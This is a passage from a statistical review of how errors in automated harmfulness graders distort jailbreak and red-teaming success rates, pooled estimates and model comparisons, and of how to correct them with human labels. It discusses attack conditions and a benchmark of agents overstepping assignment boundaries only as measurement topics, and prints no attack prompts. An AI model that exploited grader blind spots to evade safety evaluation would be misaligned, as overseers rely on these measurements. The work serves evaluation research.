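*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March audit, reports the most pessimistic results, concluding that graders do only slightly better than chance. Its researchers ran five attack conditions on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. StrongREJECT, a fine-tuned grader, scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these, and annotators on the Labelbox platform who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled another 4,272.

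Of the 6,642 labelled outputs, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so by the human labels about 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false. The paper's text swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. Its description of the scores supports the corrected figures, since it reports fewer outputs at each step up the harm scale. Part of the reason for the high rate of false flags is that one attack condition drew up to 10,000 responses per request, which created many chances for a harmless response to be flagged.

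The researchers next ran four other graders on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the average J is between 0.06 and 0.14. Changing the cut-off wouldn't make them accurate. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where guessing would give 0.5.

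These figures describe outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. It had wrongly flagged the harmless ones among them, and other graders may well do the same. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Grader A flags 80 of 100 harmful outputs and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. Grader B flags 75 of the same harmful outputs, including 70 that A flagged, and 40 of the same harmless ones, including 30 that A flagged.

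| Grader B measured on | Se | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 75/100 = 0.75 | 40/1,000 = 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Outputs that A flagged | 70/80 = 0.875 | 30/50 = 0.60 | 0.28 |

On a half-and-half sample of the outputs that A flagged, B would be right 64% of the time. Someone who saw only that sample would think B was a poor grader.

Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the audit can't show how close its four graders are to B. Its accuracies measure only how well a second grader classifies outputs that a first grader has flagged. These results matter to researchers who search thousands of responses for one success, and they are discouraging. But the audit's error rates shouldn't be used in p = Jθ + f for an evaluation that grades every output.

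Eiras and colleagues also chose their sample, but by the human label. This leaves sensitivity and specificity intact, because each is calculated only from outputs with the same human label. Choosing outputs by the grader's verdict changes both rates. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) chose its sample this way, taking 100 responses that its grader, GPT-4o-mini, had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. People then labelled all 200. By their labels, GPT-4o-mini had made 13 misses and one false alarm. The paper concludes that its reported rates of harmful responses are mild underestimates.

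Within the sample, sensitivity is 99/112, or 0.88. But the grader missed 13 harmful responses among the 100 it passed, so 13% of all passed responses may be harmful, and in most evaluations the grader passes far more than half. If it flags 10% of all responses, then 9.9% of responses are harmful and flagged, and another 11.7% are harmful and passed. The true rate of harmful responses would then be 21.6%, more than twice the reported 10%, and the sensitivity would be 0.46. The researchers balanced their sample because safe responses would otherwise have dominated it, so the flagged share of all responses was probably well below half, and the error may be worse than "mild".

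Other samples are selected in ways that bias measured accuracy in opposite directions. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters label 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic graders had disagreed, which makes graders look worse. It then left out of the comparison 108 responses that the raters finally called ambiguous or partial, which makes graders look better. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the remaining 132 responses, and Llama Guard on 102. It is hard to estimate either grader's accuracy on ordinary outputs from these results.

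### Recent models as graders

The full counts of misses and false alarms from Wan and colleagues and from Gao cover only older graders. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 date from 2024, and the HarmBench classifier is built on a model from 2023. Tests of newer models have mostly used small or selected samples.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) includes two recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as graders of 200 human-labelled responses. Ten of these were "confident misses", which people called harmful but the grader under study had confidently scored as safe. Both recent models caught the same one of the ten and missed the other nine. Among borderline responses, where the grader under study was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 58.1% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

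The result on the confident misses doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sensitivity of 10%, because that group contains only responses that another grader missed. Some of the ten labels may also be wrong or reflect disagreement about the criterion. The two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses, and in those cases the final label followed one designated person's judgement. The borderline results suggest that the newer model raises fewer false alarms on difficult responses, but they include only nine harmful responses, which is too few to compare sensitivities.

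A newer model can agree less with human labels than an older one. Given the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human labels on 82% of the 200 responses in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, compared with 93% for GPT-4o-mini and 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper doesn't report how many of Claude Sonnet 5's 36 errors were misses and how many were false alarms, so the model may just have applied the rule more strictly or more loosely than the human labelers did.

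Agreement is higher when the task is narrower. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to decide whether an answer matched a written summary of the expected unsafe answer. It agreed with one annotator on 96% of 100 examples and with the other on 95%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 97%. Matching an answer to a summary is easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful, so these figures are weak evidence about agreement on harmfulness.

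Missing verdicts are another source of error with these graders. Claude Opus 4.7 returned an empty label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted each as a negative. This would lower the grader's sensitivity by a twentieth if the empty labels fell at random, and by more if they were more common on unsafe answers. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no verdict on 8 of the 200 responses in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), which tests GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among others, counts a badly formatted verdict as an error whatever the right answer was. Two studies could therefore publish different error rates for identical grader outputs.

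### Refusals and other languages

Most of these studies measure how well graders detect harmful content, not refusals. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) covers both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged separately whether each response was a refusal and whether it gave operationally useful harmful content. The responses were in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two.

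The researchers also ran a keyword rule, which missed most soft refusals, those that deflect a request without a stock phrase. The rule would therefore understate the refusal rate of a model that often refuses this way. For harmful content, one annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing Claude's verdicts, and their agreement with Claude was κ = 0.86. The sample contained extra unsafe responses and included all three language forms, so this figure doesn't give separate error rates for English and Chinese.

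*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) covers ten languages. People judged 136 of 300 responses unsafe, and GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe. These totals show only that GPT-4o made 14 more false alarms than misses, though the paper presents them as close agreement. GPT-4o could have made 14 false alarms and no misses (J = 0.91), or 64 false alarms and 50 misses (J = 0.24).

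The same paper compares GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on responses from Llama 3 8B, without human labels. In English, GPT-4o flagged 9 responses as unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 8. In Korean, they flagged 34 and 49 respectively. In Swahili, GPT-4o put 94 of 311 responses into a third category, "invalid", which it never used in English. It called 129 of the Swahili responses unsafe, which is 41% of all responses but 59% of those it considered valid. The choice of denominator therefore changes the reported rate by 18 points, separately from any grading errors.

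## What happens to a pooled estimate if grading errors are ignored?

Suppose an analyst pools several evaluations that share a criterion, a unit of counting and a denominator, so that only their graders are a problem. In evaluation k the true rate is θ_k, and the grader has sensitivity Se_k and false-positive rate f_k. As the number of graded outputs grows, the pooled estimate tends to a weighted average of the expected observed rates. If evaluation k has a share ω_k of the total weight, that average is

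Σω_k[Se_k·θ_k + f_k(1 − θ_k)].

The analyst wanted Σω_kθ_k, so the bias is

Σω_k[f_k(1 − θ_k) − (1 − Se_k)θ_k].

Each bracket is the share of outputs that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. The number of outputs affects the bias only through the weights. Grading ten times as many outputs in every evaluation therefore narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centred on the same wrong value. Adding evaluations with similar graders has the same effect.

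### Four graders and one true rate

The four widely used graders in Wan and colleagues' comparison illustrate how large the bias can be. In this example, each grader scores a separate evaluation of 500 outputs with a true rate of exactly 50%. Each grader has the error rates from the last section, and each result equals its expected value. Real results would scatter by about two points, and real error rates would probably shift with the outputs. The table also includes results for a true rate of 5%.

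| Grader | Se | f | Reported when θ = 50% | Weight | Reported when θ = 5% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.854 | 0.027 | 44.1% | 20% | 6.9% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.938 | 0.020 | 47.9% | 20% | 6.6% | 20% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.563 | 0.006 | 28.4% | 24% | 3.4% | 38% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.271 | 0.045 | 15.8% | 37% | 5.7% | 23% |

At a true rate of 50%, the common-effect estimate is 30.7%, with a 95% interval from 28.8% to 32.6%. Q is 180, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and I² is 98%. The evaluations differ only in their graders, but a reader would conclude from these results that the models or prompts differ greatly.

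OpenAI Moderation has the lowest J of the four graders but gets the largest weight. Inverse-variance weighting estimates the variance of each result y as y(1 − y)/n, which shrinks as y moves away from 50%. OpenAI Moderation misses so many harmful outputs that its result is the furthest from 50%, so its estimated variance is the smallest.

Grading errors can also raise an evaluation's standard error, which reduces its weight in the pooled estimate. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives the example of 100 patients with a true disease rate of 10%, for which a perfect test has a standard error of 3.0 points. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the expected observed rate is 16%, and the standard error rises to 3.7 points.

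Changing the weights doesn't correct the estimate. Pooling log-odds gives more weight to reported rates nearer 50%, rather than less, because the variance of a log-odds is about 1/[ny(1 − y)]. OpenAI Moderation's weight falls to 16% and the pooled rate rises to 35.7%. A simple average gives 34.0%. No set of weights could reach 50%, because all four graders report less than that and a weighted average can't exceed its largest input.

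### Where the heterogeneity comes from

When every evaluation has the same true rate θ, observed rates differ only because Se and f differ between graders. Each observed rate is the sum of θ·Se_k and (1 − θ)f_k, so the rule for the variance of a sum gives the spurious variance between evaluations:

Var(p) = θ²Var(Se) + (1 − θ)²Var(f) + 2θ(1 − θ)Cov(Se, f).

For the four graders at θ = 50%, the three terms are 0.0230, 0.0001 and −0.0012. They add up to a variance of 0.0219, or a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the differences in sensitivity. The standard estimate of τ from the simulated results is similar, at 15.4 points.

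At θ = 5%, the weight on the sensitivity term falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, and that on the false-positive term rises from 0.25 to about 0.90. The two terms are then almost equal, even though the graders' sensitivities differ by up to 67 percentage points and their false-positive rates by only 4.

The covariance term can increase or reduce the spurious variance. If graders differ mainly in how readily they flag an output, those that flag more harmful outputs also flag more harmless ones, so the covariance is positive. It is negative here because OpenAI Moderation has both the lowest sensitivity and the highest false-positive rate.

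Real differences in the true rate also add to this variance. If the true rates vary independently of the graders, the total variance is the formula above, calculated at the average true rate, plus the average of J² times Var(θ). For the four graders the average of J² is 0.47, so the total includes less than half of the real variance but all of the spurious variance.

Grading errors can even hide real differences between models. If Llama Guard 3 grades a model with a true rate of 30% and the HarmBench classifier grades one with a true rate of 52%, both observed rates would be 29.5% and I² would be zero. So neither a low nor a high I² shows whether the true rates differ.

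### Does a random-effects model absorb the problem?

A random-effects model allows for differences among the results beyond sampling error. For the four results at a true rate of 50%, it gives nearly equal weights and a pooled estimate of 34.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.8% to 49.2%. This interval is almost eight times as wide as the common-effect one and still excludes the true rate. The Hartung–Knapp method, which analysts often prefer when there are few studies, widens it to about 10% to 58%. The wider interval contains the true rate, but it adds little to what a reader might have guessed beforehand.

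This protection weakens as more evaluations are added. With 40 evaluations, ten for each grader, the ordinary random-effects interval runs from 29.8% to 38.1%, and the common-effect interval from 30.1% to 31.3%. Both estimates now look credible but are at least 16 percentage points too low.

In the example, the random-effects model estimates the average rate these graders would report, so the result depends on how often researchers happened to choose each grader. If two more groups had used OpenAI Moderation, the simple average would fall from 34.0% to 28.0% with no change in any of the AI models tested. A random-effects estimate is still a fair summary of reported rates, provided the analyst describes it that way.

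### Do the errors average out?

When the true rate is 5%, the grading errors seem to nearly cancel out. The four graders report rates of 6.9%, 6.6%, 3.4% and 5.7%, and the simple mean is 5.6%. The inverse-variance mean is closer to the true rate, at 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.3% to 6.2%.

The pooled estimate of 5.6% consists of 3.3 points of real harm that the graders caught and 2.3 points of false alarms, which roughly offset the 1.7 points of harm they missed. About two in five flags are wrong, so the flagged outputs would be a poor guide to how the model fails. I² is 67%, so the evaluations' results still appear to differ by more than chance.

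The match also depends on the true rate. The simple mean is exactly right only when θ is 6.7%. The same four graders average 3.1% when the true rate is 1%, 15.1% when it is 20% and 34.0% when it is 50%. Errors that cancel in one pool therefore can't be expected to cancel in a pool of safer models.

Unlike sampling errors, grading errors don't have an expected value of zero. As the true rate approaches zero, graders have almost no positive cases left to miss, so their errors push the estimate up on average, and as it approaches 100%, they push it down for the opposite reason. Adding more varied graders doesn't help at either extreme, because their errors all bias the estimate in the same direction.

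### When harmful outputs are rare

At the low true rates typical of recent models, the observed rate depends largely on false positives. If θ is the true rate, raising a grader's false-positive rate by one percentage point increases the observed rate by 1 − θ points, while lowering its sensitivity by one point reduces the observed rate by θ points. At a true rate of 5%, a one-point change in the false-positive rate therefore changes the observed rate 19 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity.

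A grader's false flags outnumber its correct ones whenever the true rate θ is below f/(f + Se), where f is the grader's false positive rate and Se is its sensitivity. This threshold is 1.1% for the HarmBench classifier, 2.1% for Llama Guard 3, 3.1% for keyword matching and 14.3% for OpenAI Moderation.

Epidemiologists met the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an antibody test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If 1% of people have antibodies, 1.9% test positive. The paper also reanalyses a survey of Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 volunteers tested positive. The first specificity data for the survey's test contained 3 false positives among 371 samples without antibodies. At that rate, about 27 people in the survey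 would have tested positive even if nobody had antibodies. Because the rate itself was uncertain, the paper's exact 95% interval for the true prevalence included zero.

Some published safety results are in this range. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports unsafe response rates before any attack of 1.56% for requests about violent crime and 3.65% for requests about indiscriminate weapons. A grader with a 1.6% false-positive rate could have produced the first figure even if every response was safe. The 20.31% rate for sexual content is much harder to explain this way, because the grader would need a false-positive rate of about 20% in that category.

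Grading errors distort pass marks as well as pooled rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, converts a limit α on the true rate into a limit of f + (Se − f)α on the observed rate, where Se is the grader's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. For a true limit of 5%, the observed limit would be 6.6% with Llama Guard 3 and 3.4% with the HarmBench classifier. If a regulator or company applied an uncorrected 5% limit to the observed rates from both graders, it would in effect require a true rate below 3.3% from models graded by Llama Guard 3 but allow 7.9% from those graded by the HarmBench classifier.

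### Can grader type be a covariate?

A meta-regression predicts each evaluation's result from the evaluation's features. An analyst who knows which grader each evaluation used might add grader type as a covariate, hoping to separate the graders' errors from the true rates.

In medicine, pooled estimates of depression prevalence vary with the type of measurement. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools* (Levis, Yan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 69 meta-analyses of depression prevalence. The pooled estimates averaged 17% when the studies used diagnostic interviews, 31% when they used screening questionnaires or rating scales, and 22% when the meta-analysis mixed methods.

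Different patient populations could explain some of this gap. But 12 of the meta-analyses reported both a figure for screening tools and one for interviews or mixed methods, and the screening figure was higher in all 12, by 10 points on average. For only 17 of the 81 estimates did the abstract accurately describe how the pooled studies had identified depression.

So a covariate for grader type would often detect differences between graders, which makes it useful as a warning, but it doesn't supply the true rate. A regression on the 40 evaluations from earlier, with an indicator for each grader, would explain all the heterogeneity beyond chance. Its intercept would be 47.9% with Llama Guard 3 as the reference category and 15.8% with OpenAI Moderation. Both versions fit equally well, because the regression only describes how the graders differ from each other. The intercept could estimate the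 true rate only if some evaluations used a grader that is nearly free of error, such as careful human review.

Even then, one coefficient per grader isn't enough. At a common true rate, the difference between graders A and B is

p_B − p_A = (Se_B − Se_A)θ + (f_B − f_A)(1 − θ),

which changes with θ. OpenAI Moderation reports 28.3 points less than keyword matching when the true rate is 50% and 1.2 points less when it is 5%. When the true rate is 1%, it reports 1.2 points more. Working in log-odds wouldn't fix this, because no change of scale can turn a negative difference into a positive one.

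Levis and colleagues show the same pattern for real screening tools. With a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 questionnaire has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 87%. It would classify 16% of people as depressed when the true rate is 5%, and 23% when the true rate is 15%. The Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, with a cut-off of 11, would give an estimate twice the true rate when that rate is 5%, but almost exactly right when it is 15%. An adjustment fitted in one population would therefore be wrong in a population with a different true rate.

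Grader type is also usually a coarse label. Wan and colleagues' four GPT-4o prompts would all count as language-model graders, but their J ranges from 0.65 to 0.83. Research groups also choose graders to suit their prompts and models, so the coefficient for a grader may partly reflect real differences in what that group tested. Separating the grader's effect from those differences requires either reference labels or evaluations in which different graders label the same outputs.

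### Comparisons within one evaluation

An analyst could pool differences between models instead of levels. If each evaluation grades models A and B with the same grader, and the grader has the same error rates on both, the reported difference is J times the true one, as in the first section. It has the right sign as long as J is above zero, but is too small. Pooling the four graders' evaluations with equal weights would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6.3, because their average J is 0.63. The results would also look heterogeneous, since each grader shrinks the gap by a different amount.

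If the two true rates are equal, the two observed rates are also equal on average, so an ordinary significance test for a difference doesn't raise false alarms more often than it should. But grading errors reduce the test's power. With true rates of 2% and 4%, an evaluation that uses OpenAI Moderation needs more than 30 times as many outputs as one with a perfect grader to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

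If a grader has the same error rates on every model, its errors preserve the order of the models but change the size of the gaps between them. The errors shift each model's measured rate by f − (1 − J)θ, which depends on the model's true rate θ unless J is 1. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which uses the same five language models to re-grade apparent successes against every model it tests, argues instead that any bias in this panel shifts all the absolute rates in the same direction and leaves the gaps intact.

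Ratios behave differently. Since

p_A/p_B = (Jθ_A + f)/(Jθ_B + f),

the reported ratio equals a true ratio other than 1 only if f is zero. In that case, the sensitivity cancels. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, illustrate this with a trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of controls respond. With perfect specificity, the observed ratio remains 2 even if the measure misses half of the responders. If sensitivity is perfect and specificity is 95%, the ratio falls to 1.88.

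The loss is this small because the response rates are high. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which true event rates of 10% and 5%, measured with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, produce an observed ratio of 1.46 instead of 2. With the same sensitivity and specificity but true rates of 2% and 1%, the ratio would be only 1.15.

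Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, show that the damage depends on just two things besides the true ratio R: the true rate in the comparison group, θ_B, and the ratio Se/f, which they call the positive likelihood ratio. The expected observed ratio is

R + (1 − R)/[θ_B(Se/f − 1) + 1].

A high J therefore doesn't guarantee a good ratio. For two models with true rates of 4% and 2%, the four graders would report:

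| Grader | J | Se/f | Reported rates | Difference (true: 2 points) | Ratio (true: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.83 | 31 | 6.0% and 4.4% | 1.7 | 1.38 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.92 | 47 | 5.7% and 3.9% | 1.8 | 1.48 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.56 | 93 | 2.8% and 1.7% | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.23 | 6 | 5.4% and 5.0% | 0.5 | 1.09 |

Llama Guard 3 gives the best estimate of the difference. The HarmBench classifier gives the best estimate of the ratio because it raises so few false alarms, even though it misses almost half of the harmful outputs. Showing that a safeguard halves the rate of harmful output requires a grader with very high specificity, especially when the original rate was low.

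Odds ratios, which many meta-analyses use, are less robust. In Cappelleri and Chambers' trial the true odds ratio is 6. With perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 50%, the observed response rates would be 40% and 20%, giving an odds ratio of 2.7. The problem is smaller when events are rare, because odds are then close to rates. That may be why the median bias was only 1% to 3% in the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* when specificity was perfect and sensitivity was the same in both groups. When specificity was 0.99, the median bias ranged from 8% to 38% across scenarios and always made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

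### When the errors depend on the model

All of this assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both models. But models differ in style, length and how they refuse, and the last section showed that a change of style alone can shift a grader's error rates. If the error rates differ between the models, the estimated difference between them can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

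Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two models, A and B, that each have a true rate of 0.5. The grader's accuracy is 0.8 on both, but the expected observed rate is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B, so B looks more dangerous.

Half of the outputs are harmful, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that J = Se − f = 0.6 for both models. The observed rate is (Se + f)/2. Solving these two equations gives Se = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for model A, and Se = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for model B. In 100 outputs from A, the grader misses 12 harmful ones and raises 8 false alarms. In 100 from B, it misses 5 and raises 15 false alarms. The grader makes 20 mistakes on each model, but they lower the observed rate for A and raise it for B.

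So neither equal accuracy nor equal J is enough to make the comparison reliable. With these error rates, A can look safer than B even when it is somewhat more dangerous. If A's true rate is 60% and B's is still 50%, the observed rates are 52% for A and 60% for B. A would look more dangerous than B only if its true rate exceeded 73%.

Wan and colleagues found two graders that disagreed about real models in this way. By their human labels, the attack succeeded on 22 of 520 requests to Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 of 520 to Llama 3 (5.0%), a difference that chance easily explains. The published counts allow a separate table for each model:

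| Grader and model | Correct flags | False alarms | Se | f | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 0.77 | 0.012 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama 3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 0.23 | 0.069 | 7.7% |

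A researcher using the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama 2 is more vulnerable than Llama 3, and one using OpenAI Moderation would conclude the opposite. As the last section explained, this is because on Llama 3 the classifier missed mostly misinformation and OpenAI Moderation flagged mostly refusals.

Significance tests gave little protection against grading errors. The gap under OpenAI Moderation remained significant (p = 0.03) after correction for multiple comparisons, although the gap under the HarmBench classifier did not. A p-value measures only whether sampling chance could explain a difference in flags. However, six of Wan and colleagues' eight graders put the two models within one point of each other, so a reader who saw several graders' results would have had reason to doubt both extremes.

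The HarmBench classifier puts Llama 3 below Llama 2 by 2.5 points, and OpenAI Moderation puts it above by 4.2 points. Their average puts it above by 0.9 points, close to the 0.8-point gap in the human labels. The graders' errors nearly cancelled by chance, as they did at a true rate of 5%, and an analyst without human labels could not tell that they had.

Similar differences appear outside safety. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models graded whether answers to exam questions were correct. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the uncorrected labels put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite direction. Fiedler recommends checking whether J is equal across models before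 trusting a comparison that relies on shared error rates. Equal J isn't sufficient, though, as Fiedler notes and the example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows.

Comparisons of attacks have the same weakness, because attacks change the form of the outputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that translation into less common languages ranked first of eight attacks under the keyword rule and last under the language-model grader. Their classifier counted no successes for an attack that used fictional scenarios, while the language-model grader counted 56 in 150. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that the success rates of several attacks fall markedly after adjusting for the share of flags that are correct, and warns that some published improvements in attacks or defences may be grading artefacts. The MLCommons benchmark left one category of attack out of its quantitative results because its developers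 had found a limitation in the grader.

Disagreement between graders can sometimes reveal the problem without human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model grader gave 64% and 36%. If both graders applied the same criterion, had J above zero, and each had the same error rates on both models, they would have ranked the models in the same order. At least one of these conditions must therefore have failed, unless the reversal is due to sampling chance. Averaging the two graders' results would give 44% for Haiku and 38% for Sonnet and hide the conflict.

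## How can one evaluation be corrected with some human-checked labels?

An analyst who knows a grader's error rates can solve p = Jθ + f for the true rate:

θ = (p − f)/J = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for disease screening. Subtracting f removes the rate the grader would report if every output were harmless. Dividing by J then reverses the shrinkage that the grader's errors cause.

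In the last section's example, the HarmBench classifier flagged 142 of 500 outputs (28.4%), although the true rate was 50%. With the error rates from Wan and colleagues' data, the corrected rate is (0.284 − 0.006)/0.556 = 0.50. The correction recovers the true rate because the example used the same error rates to produce the 28.4%. In practice, the error rates are estimates and may not hold for the outputs being evaluated.

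For a given grader, the size of the correction depends on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. Where the raw rate was about 20%, the correction changed it by less than one point, because false alarms and misses nearly cancel at that rate. The same correction would lower a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

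Sometimes a grader decides only part of the result. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, a program verifies some violations and a language model grades the remaining runs. If v is the share of runs with a verified violation and q is the share of the remaining runs that the grader flags, the corrected total is v + (1 − v)(q − f)/J. *ScopeBench* reports this total as a sensitivity analysis and the verified and uncorrected rates as its main results.

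### Three sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate combines three estimates, each with its own sampling error. The evaluation's n outputs give p, the calibration set's m₁ harmful outputs give Se, and its m₀ harmless outputs give Sp. The delta method approximates the variance of the result by asking how far θ moves when each estimate moves slightly. A small change in p changes θ by 1/J times as much. For Sp the factor is (1 − θ)/J, and for Se it is −θ/J. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its estimate and adding the results gives the formula that Lee and colleagues use:

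Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J².

For the HarmBench classifier, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00041, 0.000002 and 0.00128, so the standard error is 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. Sampling error in the evaluation alone would give a standard error of 3.6 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from the sensitivity estimate, which is based on only 48 harmful outputs in Wan and colleagues' data. Even an evaluation of unlimited size would leave a standard error of 6.4 points.

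If an analyst treated the error rates as known, their 95% interval would contain the true rate only about two times in three. People could instead label a random sample of 46 outputs from the evaluation, which would estimate a rate of 50% with the same standard error of 7.4 points without using the grader.

The delta method can be inaccurate when the calibration set is small. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval by Lang and Reiczigel, which adds one correct and one incorrect label to the counts behind each error rate, makes a similar addition to the evaluation's counts, and shifts the centre slightly. In the example, this interval runs from 38% to 67%. In their simulations with Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.7, 1,000 outputs and 200 calibration labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 true rates they tried. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost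 never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 rates.

The mix of labels matters too. For a grader with Se and Sp near 1, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)√[f/(1 − Se)].

They suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind to estimate the error ratio, then collecting the rest in the proportion that ratio implies. The HarmBench classifier misses too many harmful outputs for this approximation to hold, but an analyst can minimise the variance formula directly. At a true rate of 50%, the best use of 1,040 labels would be about 900 harmful outputs and 140 harmless ones, giving a standard error of 4.0 points instead of 7.4. At a true rate of 5%, the best mix would be about three harmless outputs for each harmful one.

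Nobody knows which outputs are harmful before labelling them, so this advice is easiest to follow with sets that people have already labelled. Choosing outputs by the grader's verdict would change the error rates, as it did in the audits described earlier.

### Impossible estimates and silent graders

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative when the share of outputs flagged is below the grader's false-positive rate, and above 100% when that share is above the grader's sensitivity. If Llama Guard 3, with its false-positive rate of 2.0%, flags 5 of 500 outputs, the estimate is (0.010 − 0.020)/0.917, or −1.1%. With the HarmBench classifier, the estimate would be above 100% whenever it flagged more than 56% of outputs.

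Chance can produce an estimate below 0 or above 1. If a model never gives harmful output, the estimate should fall below 0 about half the time. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) got impossible estimates in 4% of nearly a million simulated data sets, though they warn that this share depends on the scenarios they chose. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1. But an impossible estimate can also mean that the error rates are wrong for this evaluation, and replacing it then hides the problem. If the error rates are in doubt, Flor and colleagues suggest not correcting the result until someone has checked them.

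When a grader flags nothing, p = 0 and the formula gives −f/J, which is at most zero however many harmful outputs the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case from a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate flagged a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language-model grader noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use these notes.

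Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from a grader cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. That holds if nothing is known about the grader's sensitivity, because it might be near zero. If the grader is known to catch at least half of all harmful outputs, a bound is possible. With no flags in 500 outputs, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.6%, so the true rate would be at most about 1.2%. Some graders in safety evaluations also flag almost nothing. The keyword rule in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

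When a grader has low sensitivity but still flags some outputs, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. Zhang and colleagues corrected an observed rate of 10% using sensitivities from 0.18 to 0.22 and specificities from 0.95 to 1, and got rates from 29% to 56%. They call this an illustration, partly because they had not measured specificity and because their sensitivity was measured over recurring defect patterns rather than conversations.

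### Using labels from the evaluation itself

Rogan–Gladen uses human labels only to measure the grader. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of the evaluation, the labels also estimate the true rate directly. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from this direct estimate and uses the grader to refine it:

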